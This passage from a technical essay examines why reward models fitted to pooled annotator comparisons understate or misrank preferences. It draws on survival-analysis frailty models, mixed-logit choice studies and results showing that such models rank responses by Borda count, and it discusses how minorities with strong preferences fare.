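The unstratified estimates are the most precise, but they cluster around a different number, which also depends on the study design and rose to 0.56 when more people left early. The frailty model is more precise than stratification because it makes more assumptions. When the chance of leaving depended on both the pair and the exposure, with exposure quadrupling the censoring rate, the frailty model's mean estimate fell to 0.42, while the stratified estimate barely changed, at 0.70.

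The stratified estimate can be calculated by counting pairs. Using a dataset from Rotterdam, Shinozaki and colleagues matched women with breast cancer into 446 pairs, each with one woman treated with chemotherapy and one not. The untreated woman was the first to relapse or die in 198 pairs, and the treated woman in 135. The stratified estimate of the hazard ratio is therefore 198/135, or 1.47, compared with 1.33 from the unstratified model. The unstratified estimate is closer to 1, as expected, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

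Stratifying by pair resembles analysing choices within an annotator, because both compare outcomes that share the same hidden characteristics. The unstratified model is more like asking one group of people to score A and another group to score B. An ordinary preference comparison already removes the effect of an annotator's leniency, since one person judges both responses. Tastes are harder to remove, because when a person chooses between a religious reply and a secular one, a single choice can't separate their liking for religious replies from the shared reward difference. Several choices by the same person can help separate the two, provided the dataset records who made them.

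### Balance does not prevent attenuation

Randomising a treatment gives the treated and untreated groups similar hidden characteristics but, as Neuhaus and Jewell showed, this balance doesn't prevent attenuation. In *Bias and Sensitivity Analysis When Estimating Treatment Effects from the Cox Model*, Lin, Logan and Henley (2013) separate the effect of omitting a perfectly balanced variable from the effects of confounding (hidden differences between the groups) and censoring. They find that the omission alone still pulls the estimated log hazard ratio toward zero. If the omitted variable has only two values, the attenuation levels off before the estimate reaches zero. As the variable's effect grows, people with one value stop providing information about the treatment, but people with the other value still do.

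Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give a more extreme example with a yes-or-no outcome. In their hypothetical trial, a randomly assigned treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10. Patients' log-odds without treatment are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The outcome rate is 50% without treatment and about 62% with it, so the odds ratio for the whole trial is only about 1.6. This is because most patients are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, whatever their treatment, so treatment changes the outcome mainly for patients near the middle of the range.

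In PRISM, annotators' tastes may be correlated with the pairs they see. Assigning pairs to annotators at random when collecting reward-model data would prevent this correlation, but differences in taste would still shrink the pooled log-odds toward zero.

Survival analysts disagree about how much attenuation to expect. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, argue that critics have overstated it. They simulated trials in which the treatment doubled the hazard and half the participants had a hidden susceptibility. When susceptibility also doubled the hazard, the estimated log hazard ratio was 2% too small. It was 18% too small when susceptibility multiplied the hazard by 5, 38% when by 10, and 58% when by 25. They consider it implausible in epidemiology for such a susceptibility to multiply the hazard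 by 15 or more, and they cite a review of 27 large trials that found no systematic attenuation.

This reassurance only partly applies to reward models. With the tenfold susceptibility, the shortfall was only 6% when 14% of participants had an event, because few people had left the comparison. Reward models have no equivalent of a study in which most people never have the event, because a forced choice between two responses always produces a winner. In two equal camps whose odds of choosing A differ by a factor of 10, pooling removes 26% of an average difference of 0.69. The camps in the grieving-user example differ by a factor of 55. A difference that large would be extraordinary for a medical risk factor but is less surprising for opinions about religion.

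When each person has only one event, correcting the attenuation requires an assumption about the frailty distribution. In *The Role of Frailty Models and Accelerated Failure Time Models*, Keiding, Andersen and Klein analysed 205 patients after surgery for melanoma. The coefficient for the logarithm of tumour thickness was 0.61 without frailty, 1.37 with a gamma frailty, and between the two with an inverse Gaussian frailty. The model with a stable frailty had exactly the same likelihood as the model without frailty.

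Keiding and colleagues got more stable estimates by modelling the logarithm of survival time directly. On that scale, frailty adds noise to people's survival times but leaves the coefficients unchanged, and their different frailty models gave similar results. Likewise, if someone recorded the finishing times in the race between responses, the average log time for B minus that for A would equal d, however much the frailties varied. Preference labels record only the winner, so the reward difference can be measured only relative to the noise, and any extra noise makes it look smaller.

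### Where the analogy breaks down

Selection among survivors also distorts hazard ratios, and this has no counterpart in a single comparison. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe a hypothetical cancer trial with equal numbers of patients with and without other illnesses. Treatment halves the yearly hazard in both subgroups, from 7.5% for patients with other illnesses and from 2.5% for those without. In the first year, the combined hazard ratio is exactly 0.5. More high-risk patients then die without treatment than with it, so the untreated survivors are healthier on average than the treated survivors. By the fifth year the combined ratio is about 0.51, even though the ratio in each subgroup is still 0.5.

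The attenuation in that trial therefore builds up over time. *Cox regression can be collapsible and Aalen regression can be non-collapsible* shows that it would disappear if the treatment and the hidden variables stayed independent among the people still at risk. An annotator's choice has no such group of people still at risk, and its attenuation is present from the start, as in the trial that Daniel and colleagues describe. They show that the two effects have the same mathematical form once hazards are converted into the probability of an event by a given date. But findings about fading treatment effects or early departures from a study do not apply directly to preference labels.

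Most of these examples assume that the treatment multiplies everyone's hazard by the same amount. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2024), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, also let the effect vary between people, so the treatment can help some and harm others. In their examples, the same observed hazard ratio could arise from any causal hazard ratio. Reward models have a similar problem when the distribution of annotators' tastes is skewed, because the pooled log-odds can then be larger than the average difference or have the opposite sign.

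Post and colleagues define the causal ratio by averaging hazards, whereas the population-average difference averages their logarithms. In the grieving-user example, the two camps have hazard ratios of 20 and 0.37 in favour of the religious reply. If their baselines are the same, the ratio of average hazards is about 10, or 2.3 on the log scale. The average of the two log hazard ratios is 1, and the pooled log-odds are 0.45. Anyone who calls 0.45 too small has to specify which average they are comparing it with.

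The pooled figure can also be the right one. Shinozaki and colleagues treat the marginal and within-pair hazard ratios as complementary, and Daniel and colleagues treat them as different quantities. How to interpret the marginal ratio remains contested, and Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) suggest in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* that other measures of effect may be preferable. Dumas and Stensrud favour survival probabilities, because the probability for a whole population is the weighted average of those for its subgroups. The equivalent for preference data is the share of annotators who choose each response, which has a clear meaning even if we don't know how strongly anyone feels.

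## What choice modelling shows when a single logit is replaced by a mixed logit

Economists face the same problem when they fit one logit model to the choices of many consumers. They want to forecast market shares and measure how strongly people value things, such as an hour saved on a journey. The mixed logit, which two groups studying car demand introduced in 1980, serves both purposes by giving each person their own tastes. Researchers have fitted it and the standard logit to the same choices, and comparing the results gives some idea of how much preference strength a pooled model loses on real data.

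### A logit with a distribution of tastes

Let x be the list of an option's attributes, such as price and size, and let wᵢ be the weights that person i gives them. The utility of option j to person i is

uᵢⱼ = wᵢ · xⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where the dot means a weighted sum and ε is Gumbel noise, drawn afresh for every option and every choice. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the personal difference dᵢ is wᵢ · (x_A − x_B). A standard logit gives everybody the same weights. A mixed logit treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution g. The analyst chooses the form of g, and the data determine its mean and spread. The probability that a randomly drawn person chooses A is then an average over all the weights that person might have:

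P(A preferred to B) = ∫ [1 / (1 + e^(−w·(x_A − x_B)))] g(w) dw

The mixed logit therefore contains both of the quantities that are confused in pooling. The mean of g gives the population-average difference, and the log-odds of the integral are the pooled log-odds. If g allows only a few distinct sets of weights, economists call the mixed logit a latent class model. The grieving-user population, with its two camps, can be described by such a model.

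When the same person makes several choices, the formula multiplies the logit probabilities of those choices before averaging over w. This is how repeated choices reveal tastes. Suppose each annotator chooses twice between a religious and a secular reply, with fresh noise each time. Two camps with differences of 3 and −1 produce the same share of religious choices as identical annotators with a difference of 0.45, but not the same pairs of choices:

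| One person's two choices | Two camps | Identical annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Religious both times | 49% | 37% |
| One of each | 24% | 48% |
| Secular both times | 27% | 15% |

The integral rarely has an exact solution, so researchers approximate it by drawing several hundred sets of weights from g, calculating the probability of a person's whole sequence of choices under each set, and averaging the results. They then adjust the parameters of g to make the observed sequences as probable as possible.

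In *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, Revelt and Train (1998) applied the method to households choosing appliances. In *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, they analysed 6,081 choices between refrigerators by 401 customers of a Californian electricity company. Apart from the money it saved, the offer of a rebate had an average weight of 0.02, which is practically zero and would by itself imply that customers didn't care about the offer. But the weights had a standard deviation of 1.30, and about half the customers were drawn to a refrigerator because it came with a rebate, while about half were put off. Revelt and Train suggest that some people took the rebate as evidence that the company believed its own claims about savings, while others suspected that the appliance wouldn't sell on its merits.

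Differences in taste are much harder to detect when each person makes only one choice. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, simulated samples of 1,000 people who each chose once among three options. Half gave an attribute a weight of 1.5 and half gave it −0.5, so they disagreed about whether it was good or bad. A test for varying tastes with a 5% false-positive rate detected the disagreement in only 8.2% of the samples. McFadden and Train say this kind of variation is hard to distinguish from additional noise.

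### What the approximation theorem promises

McFadden and Train also proved the result that economists usually cite when they adopt the mixed logit. If each person in a population chooses the option with the highest utility, and utilities are bounded, vary continuously with the attributes and almost never tie, then some mixed logit gives choice probabilities arbitrarily close to the population's true ones.

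The proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial in the attributes and the person's characteristics, with coefficients that vary from person to person. It then adds Gumbel noise so small that it seldom changes which option the person chooses. Each person's choices then follow a logit with that person's coefficients, so the population follows a mixture of logits. A standard logit can't reproduce the grieving-user population's log-odds around a cycle of three replies, whereas a mixed logit with two classes reproduces them exactly.

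The theorem establishes that a suitable distribution exists, but not which one it is or how many polynomial terms it needs. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, complain that practitioners often assume the theorem covers mixed logits with normally distributed weights, which it does not. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, add that it also does not hold when analysts take the common shortcut of forcing the weights on different attributes to be uncorrelated.

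Matching the probabilities also doesn't guarantee the right preference strengths, because populations with very different strengths can produce identical vote shares, as in the example of Hougaard's stable frailties. McFadden and Train describe an extreme case in which the polynomial and the distribution are exactly right and the true choices contain no Gumbel noise. The fit then keeps improving as the model's noise shrinks relative to the weights, so the estimated weights grow without limit. They consider this unlikely in practice because real specifications always omit something.

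### Car buyers who chose once

The first comparison comes from a survey of Californian households about cars that run on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* (Brownstone and Train, 1999) explains that each questionnaire presented three hypothetical vehicles with different fuels, each available in two body types, and the respondent picked one of the six combinations. McFadden and Train report a standard logit for the 4,654 respondents, a mixed logit from Brownstone and Train in which four tastes vary across respondents, and their own version with six. The log-likelihood in the last row is the sum of the log probabilities each model gave to the actual choices, so a figure closer to zero means a better fit.

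| Attribute | Standard logit | Four tastes vary | Six tastes vary | Growth, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (adjusted for income) | −0.185 | −0.264 | −0.362 | 2.0 times |
| Range | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.675 | 1.9 times |
| Operating cost | −0.768 | −1.224 | −1.806 | 2.4 times |
| Luggage space | 0.501 | 1.702 | 2.263 | 4.5 times |
| Being a van | −0.799 | −0.816 | −0.819 | 1.0 times |
| Log-likelihood | −7,392 | −7,375 | −7,359 | |

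The weights grow because the mixed logit measures them in a smaller unit. Brownstone and Train divide the unobserved part of utility into personal tastes and leftover noise, and set the scale by fixing the size of the leftover noise. A standard logit has no separate term for tastes, so it treats them as noise and fixes the size of the total. The same concern about price therefore gets a smaller weight when the unit includes people's differing views on electric cars, and a larger one when the unit includes only the noise left after accounting for those views. On this reading, a doubled price weight implies that tastes made up about three quarters of the variance that the standard logit treated as noise. The price weight grew even though both mixed models held it constant across people.

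Willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the weight on price, so the standard logit would still give the right trade-offs if every weight had doubled. Moving from the standard logit to the mixed logit with six varying tastes changes willingness to pay for an extra hundred miles of range by only 1%. But willingness to pay for luggage space more than doubles, and the price cut needed to make up for a vehicle being a van falls by almost half. The luggage figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.64 on the weight of 2.263.

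The design of the survey probably explains why the van weight barely changed. Someone who dislikes electric cars dislikes them in both body types, so that taste cancels when they choose between the two. It doesn't cancel when they compare cars with different fuels, and those are the comparisons that show how much they care about range or running costs. A taste for religious replies also cancels when both replies are religious.

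The log-likelihood improved by less than half of 1% while the weight on price doubled. The models with small and large weights fit the observed choices almost equally well, so predictive fit is weak evidence of which weights are right. McFadden and Train found several other combinations of varying tastes that fitted as well or slightly better. This is expected when each person chooses only once. Fiebig and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Harris and Keane that the likelihood is extremely flat in that situation.

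### Travellers who chose up to eight times

Hess and Rose's *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* uses a Danish survey with more choices per person and fewer attributes. In it, 2,197 travellers each made up to eight choices between two routes that differed only in time and cost, for a total of 17,020 choices. The table shows the weights on one minute and one Danish krone, without their minus signs. The means for the lognormal model are calculated from Hess and Rose's estimates. Both mixed models allow a person's weights on time and cost to be correlated.

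| Model | One minute, median | One minute, mean | One krone, median | One krone, mean | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logit | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.058 | −11,379 |
| Mixed, normal weights | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −9,654 |
| Mixed, lognormal weights | 0.17 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 5.78 | −9,327 |

This time the fit improves by 15% with normally distributed weights and 18% with lognormal ones, because the mixed models can use the consistency of each person's choices. The weights again grow unevenly, with the one on time almost tripling and the one on cost becoming more than five times as large in the normal model. The standard logit implies a value of 38 kroner an hour, whereas the ratio of the median weights is 21 kroner with normal weights and 26 with lognormal ones.

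Normally distributed weights implausibly imply that 37% of the travellers prefer a longer journey and 10% prefer to pay more. They also make the average value of time impossible to calculate, as Hess and Train explain, because some people's weight on cost is close to zero and dividing by it gives unbounded values. Lognormal weights keep the right sign for everyone and fit better.

But lognormal weights also produce an average weight on cost that is 100 times the standard logit's, compared with five times under normal weights. The choice of distribution greatly changes the mean but hardly affects the median. A lognormal distribution has a long tail of people who almost always take the cheaper route. Eight choices can show that a traveller is very sensitive to cost, but they can't distinguish a weight of 5 from a weight of 50 if either would make every choice nearly certain, so the estimated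 size of such large weights depends on the shape of the assumed distribution.

In this survey, the standard logit clearly understates the preference weight of a typical traveller, by a factor of between three and seven. But the choices barely determine how far it understates the mean weight, even with eight choices per person and only two attributes. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to recover the population-average difference from preference labels.

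### Do people differ in taste or in sensitivity?

Some people put more weight on every attribute than others do, a sensitivity variation that choice modellers call scale variation. Since the late 1990s, some choice modellers have argued that much of the apparent variation in taste in mixed logits is really variation in scale.

Fiebig and colleagues built a generalised multinomial logit, which multiplies a common set of weights by a personal sensitivity, sᵢ, and adds personal departures for each attribute. If sensitivity doesn't vary between people, the model becomes an ordinary mixed logit with normally distributed weights. They fitted several versions to ten surveys on subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a version with varying sensitivity did better than the mixed logit in all ten surveys. In three of them, the preferred version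 had varying sensitivity and no other differences in taste. The added flexibility captured people who decide almost entirely on one attribute, as well as people whose choices look close to random.

Hess and Rose accept that people differ in sensitivity, but argue that the generalised model cannot measure those differences. Choices depend only on the product of sensitivity and taste, so a person who cares twice as much about everything behaves exactly like a person with half the noise. A mixed logit whose weights can be correlated already allows for people whose weights are all large or all small. On their account, the generalised model fits better because multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one gives the weights a more flexible distribution.

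In the Danish data, Hess and Rose could not distinguish varying sensitivity from correlated tastes. Adding a personal sensitivity term to the model with normal weights raised the log-likelihood by 307, which looks like strong evidence that sensitivity varies. Lognormal weights provide a sharper test, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. A model with correlated lognormal tastes and no sensitivity term had a log-likelihood of −9,326.7, and one with uncorrelated lognormal tastes and a sensitivity term had −9,326.5. These are two descriptions of the same model, so no amount of such data could favour either.

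Assuming that only sensitivity varies can also distort estimates. Hess and Rose fitted a model in which all travellers had the same relative tastes and differed only in sensitivity. It fit much better than the standard logit, but the estimated value of an hour fell from 38 kroner to 9. The sensitivity term had probably absorbed differences in taste.

Fiebig and colleagues have evidence that their method can work. They simulated 20 datasets, each with 79 people making 32 choices. The true spread of sensitivity, or scale, was 0.890, and their average estimate was 0.891. However, the simulated people came from the same distributions that the model assumes, and Hess and Train object that only the assumed shapes of those distributions separate variation in taste from variation in scale. The two sides are closer than they appear, since Fiebig and colleagues describe varying taste and varying scale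 as two ways of specifying how weights are distributed.

Hess and Train give an example in which the weights on rebates and on cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3 across customers. People who like one incentive may tend to like the other, people who dislike borrowing may want rebates instead, and people whose choices have little noise will have large weights on both. The 0.3 is the net result of these three causes, and researchers can't tell from the choices how much each contributes.

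Some differences in taste can still be identified. A difference in noise cannot explain why one traveller would pay 10 kroner to save an hour and another would pay 60. The dispute also does not affect the population-average difference, which averages the product of each person's sensitivity and taste, because that product is the same however one divides it between the two. The dispute does matter for the objection that a plain average gives extra weight to people who choose consistently, because that objection is weaker if large weights reflect strong feelings. Hess and Rose recommend using other information, such as respondents' measured characteristics or a separate measure of how engaged they were with the survey.

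### From designed attributes to learned features

Pooled reward models also treat lasting differences between annotators as noise, so the mechanism that makes the weights grow with a mixed logit applies directly to them. The car survey suggests that pooling will shrink learned preference strengths unevenly, and that a developer who compares models by how well they predict labels may not notice.

Economists can often ignore the overall scale because it cancels out when they divide by the weight on price to calculate willingness to pay. Preference datasets have no price, so an error in scale carries over into the training of the language model.

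The number of features is a larger obstacle. Hess and Train recommend estimating the correlations between all the weights. With the two attributes in the Danish survey, there is only one correlation to estimate. A reward model with 4,096 features would have about 8.4 million variances and covariances, far more than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. MixDPO, which uses the mixed logit to train language models, therefore has to simplify drastically, as would any other adaptation.

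The number of labels per annotator can overstate how much preference data reveal about any one taste. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, while each traveller in the Danish data made at most eight choices. But every Danish choice traded time against money, so all of a traveller's choices help estimate the same two weights. A PRISM annotator's 19 comparisons may cover cooking, politics and grief, and perhaps only one of them sets a religious reply against a secular one. For estimating that taste, the data are closer to the car survey, in which each person made a single choice.

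Survey designers also decide in advance which attributes might matter and vary them deliberately, whereas a reward model learns its features from text and labels. The learned features could therefore miss the tastes on which people are most divided. The rebate offer attracted about as many customers as it repelled, so including it would hardly have improved a standard logit's predictions. A feature of responses that divides annotators in the same way adds just as little to a pooled model's predictions, so training may leave it only weakly represented. A mixed logit fitted afterwards to the learned features could then capture little of the disagreement.

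## What one reward fitted to many people represents, and how minorities fare

A mixed logit can describe a divided population because it gives each person their own weights. A pooled reward model gives each response one number, and those numbers have to account for every comparison. They can match the vote split exactly for a single pair, but usually not for three or more responses, in which case the training loss determines the compromise.

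### One reward cannot fit every pair

Take three responses, X, Y and Z, and one annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model. That annotator's choice probabilities satisfy

P(X over Y) × P(Y over Z) × P(Z over X) = P(X over Z) × P(Z over Y) × P(Y over X)

because both sides reduce to the same fraction when written out in rewards. Shirali and colleagues use this rule to prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model, since averaging over annotators can break the equality. In their example, two equally common types of annotator give the three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and of 1, 2 and 4. The pooled log-odds are 1.00 for Y over X and 1.42 for Z over Y, which sum to 2.42, but they are 2.40 for Z over X. The misfit is tiny because both types rank the responses in the same order. In the grieving-user example, where the camps disagreed, the two steps summed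 to 0.90 and the direct comparison gave only 0.23.

Majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups have strong preferences, and the first ranks the responses X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two thirds of annotators then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use such a cycle in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show how badly a single reward can fail. The log-odds of these three preferences sum to about 2.1, but the corresponding reward differences must sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although annotators split two to one.

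Whether this conflict arises depends on the reward model's features. If they don't distinguish X from Z, the model has to score the two alike, and its inputs contain no cycle. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one caused by missing detail and the other by votes that no reward can reconcile. Richer features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second. On three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. In principle, extra features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a model doesn't have to use them, so the higher losses with many features probably reflect the limits of training.

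### What the fitted rewards preserve

Consider what happens to the training loss when one response's reward rises slightly. On each comparison that includes the response, the loss changes in proportion to the predicted probability that it wins minus the share of annotators who chose it. At the best fit these changes cancel out, so for every response

average predicted win rate = average observed win rate

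Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the fitted rewards are the solution to these equations, which have one extra term when training also penalises large rewards. A pooled model can therefore be wrong about every pair, as long as its errors cancel for each response.

The same condition implies that, when the dataset contains every pair equally often, a response that wins more often overall gets a higher reward. Suppose X wins more often overall than Y but its reward is no higher. The model would then predict that X does no better than Y against any third response and wins at most half of its comparisons with Y. X's predicted overall win rate would therefore be no higher than Y's, which contradicts the condition.

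Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models trained on mixed populations order responses by Borda count, a voting rule. In an election, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. For reward models, a response's Borda count is its average probability of beating another response.

A response's Borda count depends on where annotators rank it, not on how much more they value it than the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators choose without noise, the count is the response's average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. In one of their examples, 60% of annotators value response X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response Y is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the others, and response Z is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each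 pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. But Y has the highest Borda count, because 90% of annotators prefer it to Z, so a pooled reward model would rank it first.

They also trained a reward model on simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 was worth its number to every annotator. A response at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half the annotators and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value. The Borda count heavily penalizes responses that annotators disagree about. The top response, with an average value of 1, has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as a response worth only 0.45 to everyone.

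The Borda count sometimes gives the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it matches the order of the population averages if annotators' departures from those averages are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. Hougaard's stable frailties meet both conditions when they are drawn independently for each response. Tastes for religious replies meet neither condition, because they carry over from one religious reply to another and vary more than tastes for recipes.

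Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It uses the same logistic loss, but replaces the reward with λ times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference policy, the model before this training. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, responses with higher Borda counts end up with higher ratios.

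These theorems apply to an idealised dataset in which each response has its own freely adjustable reward and annotators compare it with others many times. In practice, most responses appear in only one comparison, and the model relies on features that responses share. The theorems are therefore best read as describing what the training loss favours given enough data and a flexible enough model.

### The answer depends on which pairs annotators compare

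Unlike the population-average difference between two responses, a response's win rate depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose a developer has three replies for the grieving user. O is secular and A is religious. Half the annotators prefer A to O by 3, and the other half prefer O to A by 1. C asks the user to say more about what happened, and every annotator prefers it to O by 0.6. On average, A is better than O by 1 and C is better than O by 0.6, so the population average favours A.

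If annotators only ever compare A with O and C with O, the model can fit both votes exactly. It gives A a reward of 0.45 and C a reward of 0.6, with O at zero, so C comes first. Now let annotators compare A with C as well. Those who like the religious reply prefer A by 2.4 and the others prefer C by 1.6, so A wins 54% of these comparisons. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, A comes first:

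| Reply | Population average, relative to O | Reward from comparisons with O only | Average win rate, all pairs | Reward from all pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (religious) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 58% | 0.56 |
| C (asks for more) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.49 |
| O (secular) | 0 | 0 | 37% | 0 |

The order switches once about 17% of the comparisons are between A and C, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change either result.

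Small changes in how often each response is sampled can reverse DPO's ranking when two responses have similar average values. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. DPO ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below the first when that share is 4%.

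Shirali and colleagues tested how common this is using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as the responses to be ranked, grouped participants by political leaning, and inferred each group's rewards from how often its members picked each option. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

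These figures give only a rough idea of the risk for reward models, because they come from survey answers rather than chatbot replies, and because sorting people into a few political groups hides the disagreement within each group. Shirali and colleagues also report that the Borda count and the average reward give the same ranking for most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike.

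Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because they give one kind of response more weight as an opponent. If the dataset in the three-reply example contained three almost identical versions of O instead of one, and annotators compared all pairs equally often, C would overtake A. Procaccia and colleagues demonstrate the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original dataset gave its highest average reward to descriptions focused on romance. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions to the dataset, those focused on art received the highest average reward instead.

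The proposed remedy gives each response less weight the more it resembles others in the dataset. With this weighting, adding the copies hardly changed the rewards for the three topics. The method makes the learned reward depend less on which responses happen to be sampled, but it still ranks responses by a weighted win rate, which can differ from the population average.

Developers commonly sample the responses from current language models, so those models largely determine which replies a given reply is compared with. Zhang and colleagues found that these models seldom produce replies that express traditional values. A religious reply's reward would therefore depend mostly on how often annotators prefer it to secular replies, much as A's reward depended on its comparisons with O when A was compared with nothing else.

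### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, whatever its training loss, can in general recover the population average from the same labels, even if it has unlimited data and only has to put responses in the right order. Their proof compares two populations. In the first, half the annotators prefer A by 3 and half prefer B by 1, as in the grieving-user example. In the second, half prefer A by 1 and half prefer B by 3. The average preference for A is therefore 1 in the first population and −1 in the second. If annotators choose without noise, both populations split evenly, so a method that sees only the votes has to give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

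With Bradley–Terry noise, these two populations can be told apart, because A wins 61% of the votes in the first and 39% in the second. But this no longer works if we multiply everyone's differences by 100 and add indifferent annotators until they make up 99% of each population. The averages are still 1 and −1, but A's share of the votes is 50% in both populations, to far more decimal places than any dataset could resolve. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of dilution to prove that the order of the average rewards cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, for any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards.

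Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result about the size of reward differences, using just two Bradley–Terry annotators and two responses, A and B. For any method a developer uses, there are two annotators for whom the learned rewards are arbitrarily far from the average of their own. For example, if both annotators choose A 66.7% of the time, the reward difference between A and B averages 0.69. If one chooses A 99.9% of the time and the other 33.4%, A still gets about two thirds of the vote, but the average difference is 3.1. With A's share held at two thirds, that average keeps growing as the first annotator approaches certainty.

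*What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that anonymous choices still identify which way a population leans on a given question, though not how much of its disagreement is persistent. The impossibility results also describe worst cases. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem is compatible with positive results for populations made up of a few types, provided there are enough different responses. Otherwise, a developer has to assume something about how disagreement is distributed or record which annotator made each choice.

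Comparisons also limit which targets a developer can use in place of the average. They don't show how lenient a person is in general, so adding a constant to all of one annotator's rewards changes nothing in the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only ways of combining rewards whose ranking is unaffected by such constants. This excludes Nash welfare and rules that maximise the reward of the worst-off group, unless the developer has some other way to fix each person's zero point. The plain average is the weighted sum that treats people equally.

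### How strong preferences lose weight

When a reward model built on features is at its best fit, it satisfies a version of the win-rate condition for each feature. The prediction error on a comparison is the predicted probability that the first response wins minus the observed result. If each error is multiplied by the first response's feature value minus the second's, the products average to zero across all comparisons.

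Aouad and colleagues use this condition to derive the reweighting described earlier, in which people with near-certain choices count for less when feature differences are normally distributed. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal variables, multiplying a person's choice probabilities by the feature differences and averaging gives that person's own weights times the average slope of the logistic curve at their reward differences. That slope equals p(1 − p), the variance of the person's choice, so each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices.

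One of their examples shows how this can create a preference that the average annotator does not have. Suppose half the annotators give factual accuracy a weight of 2 and religious tone a weight of −1, while the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0. If the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average slope is 0.14 for the first group, whose preferences are stronger overall, and 0.21 for the second. The first group's dislike of religious tone therefore only partly cancels the second group's liking for it, and the pooled model gives tone a positive weight, about 23% as large as its weight on accuracy.

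As an annotator's preferences get stronger, their influence on the pooled reward levels off rather than falling to zero, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that the annotators who care most are ignored in the limit. The slope approaches zero, but it multiplies weights that grow as fast as it shrinks. In the same setting, an annotator whose weights have overall size 1 contributes 0.21 to the pooled total, one with size 10 contributes 0.39, and nobody can contribute more than 0.40.

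### A minority with more at stake

This cap matters most when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves answers for the majority, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

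Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4. The average difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which favours B. But A gets 73% of the majority's votes and 2% of the minority's, or 51.7% of all votes, so the pooled log-odds are +0.07, which favours A. Aouad and colleagues show that the harm in examples like this has no upper limit. If the minority preferred B by 40, the average would be −11.3, but the pooled log-odds would still be +0.05.

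A minority's size matters far more than how strongly it holds its preference. When the majority prefers A by a reward difference of 1, a minority of less than about 32% can't reverse the result, however strongly it prefers B. If that difference is 3, even a 47% minority can't reverse it.

Counting annotators' choices, rather than averaging the strength of their preferences, can be defended as resembling one person, one vote, which many people consider fair. An annotator who prefers A by 1 and compares the pair 100 times would choose A about 73 times and B 27 times, a net gain of 46 votes for A. Someone who prefers A by 4 adds a net 96 votes, and someone who prefers it by 40 adds 100. Stronger preferences still count for more, but nobody can contribute more than one vote per comparison. Under a plain average, the third annotator would count 40 times as much as the first. A few people who found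 any mention of another religion intolerable could then decide how a chatbot talks about religion with everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

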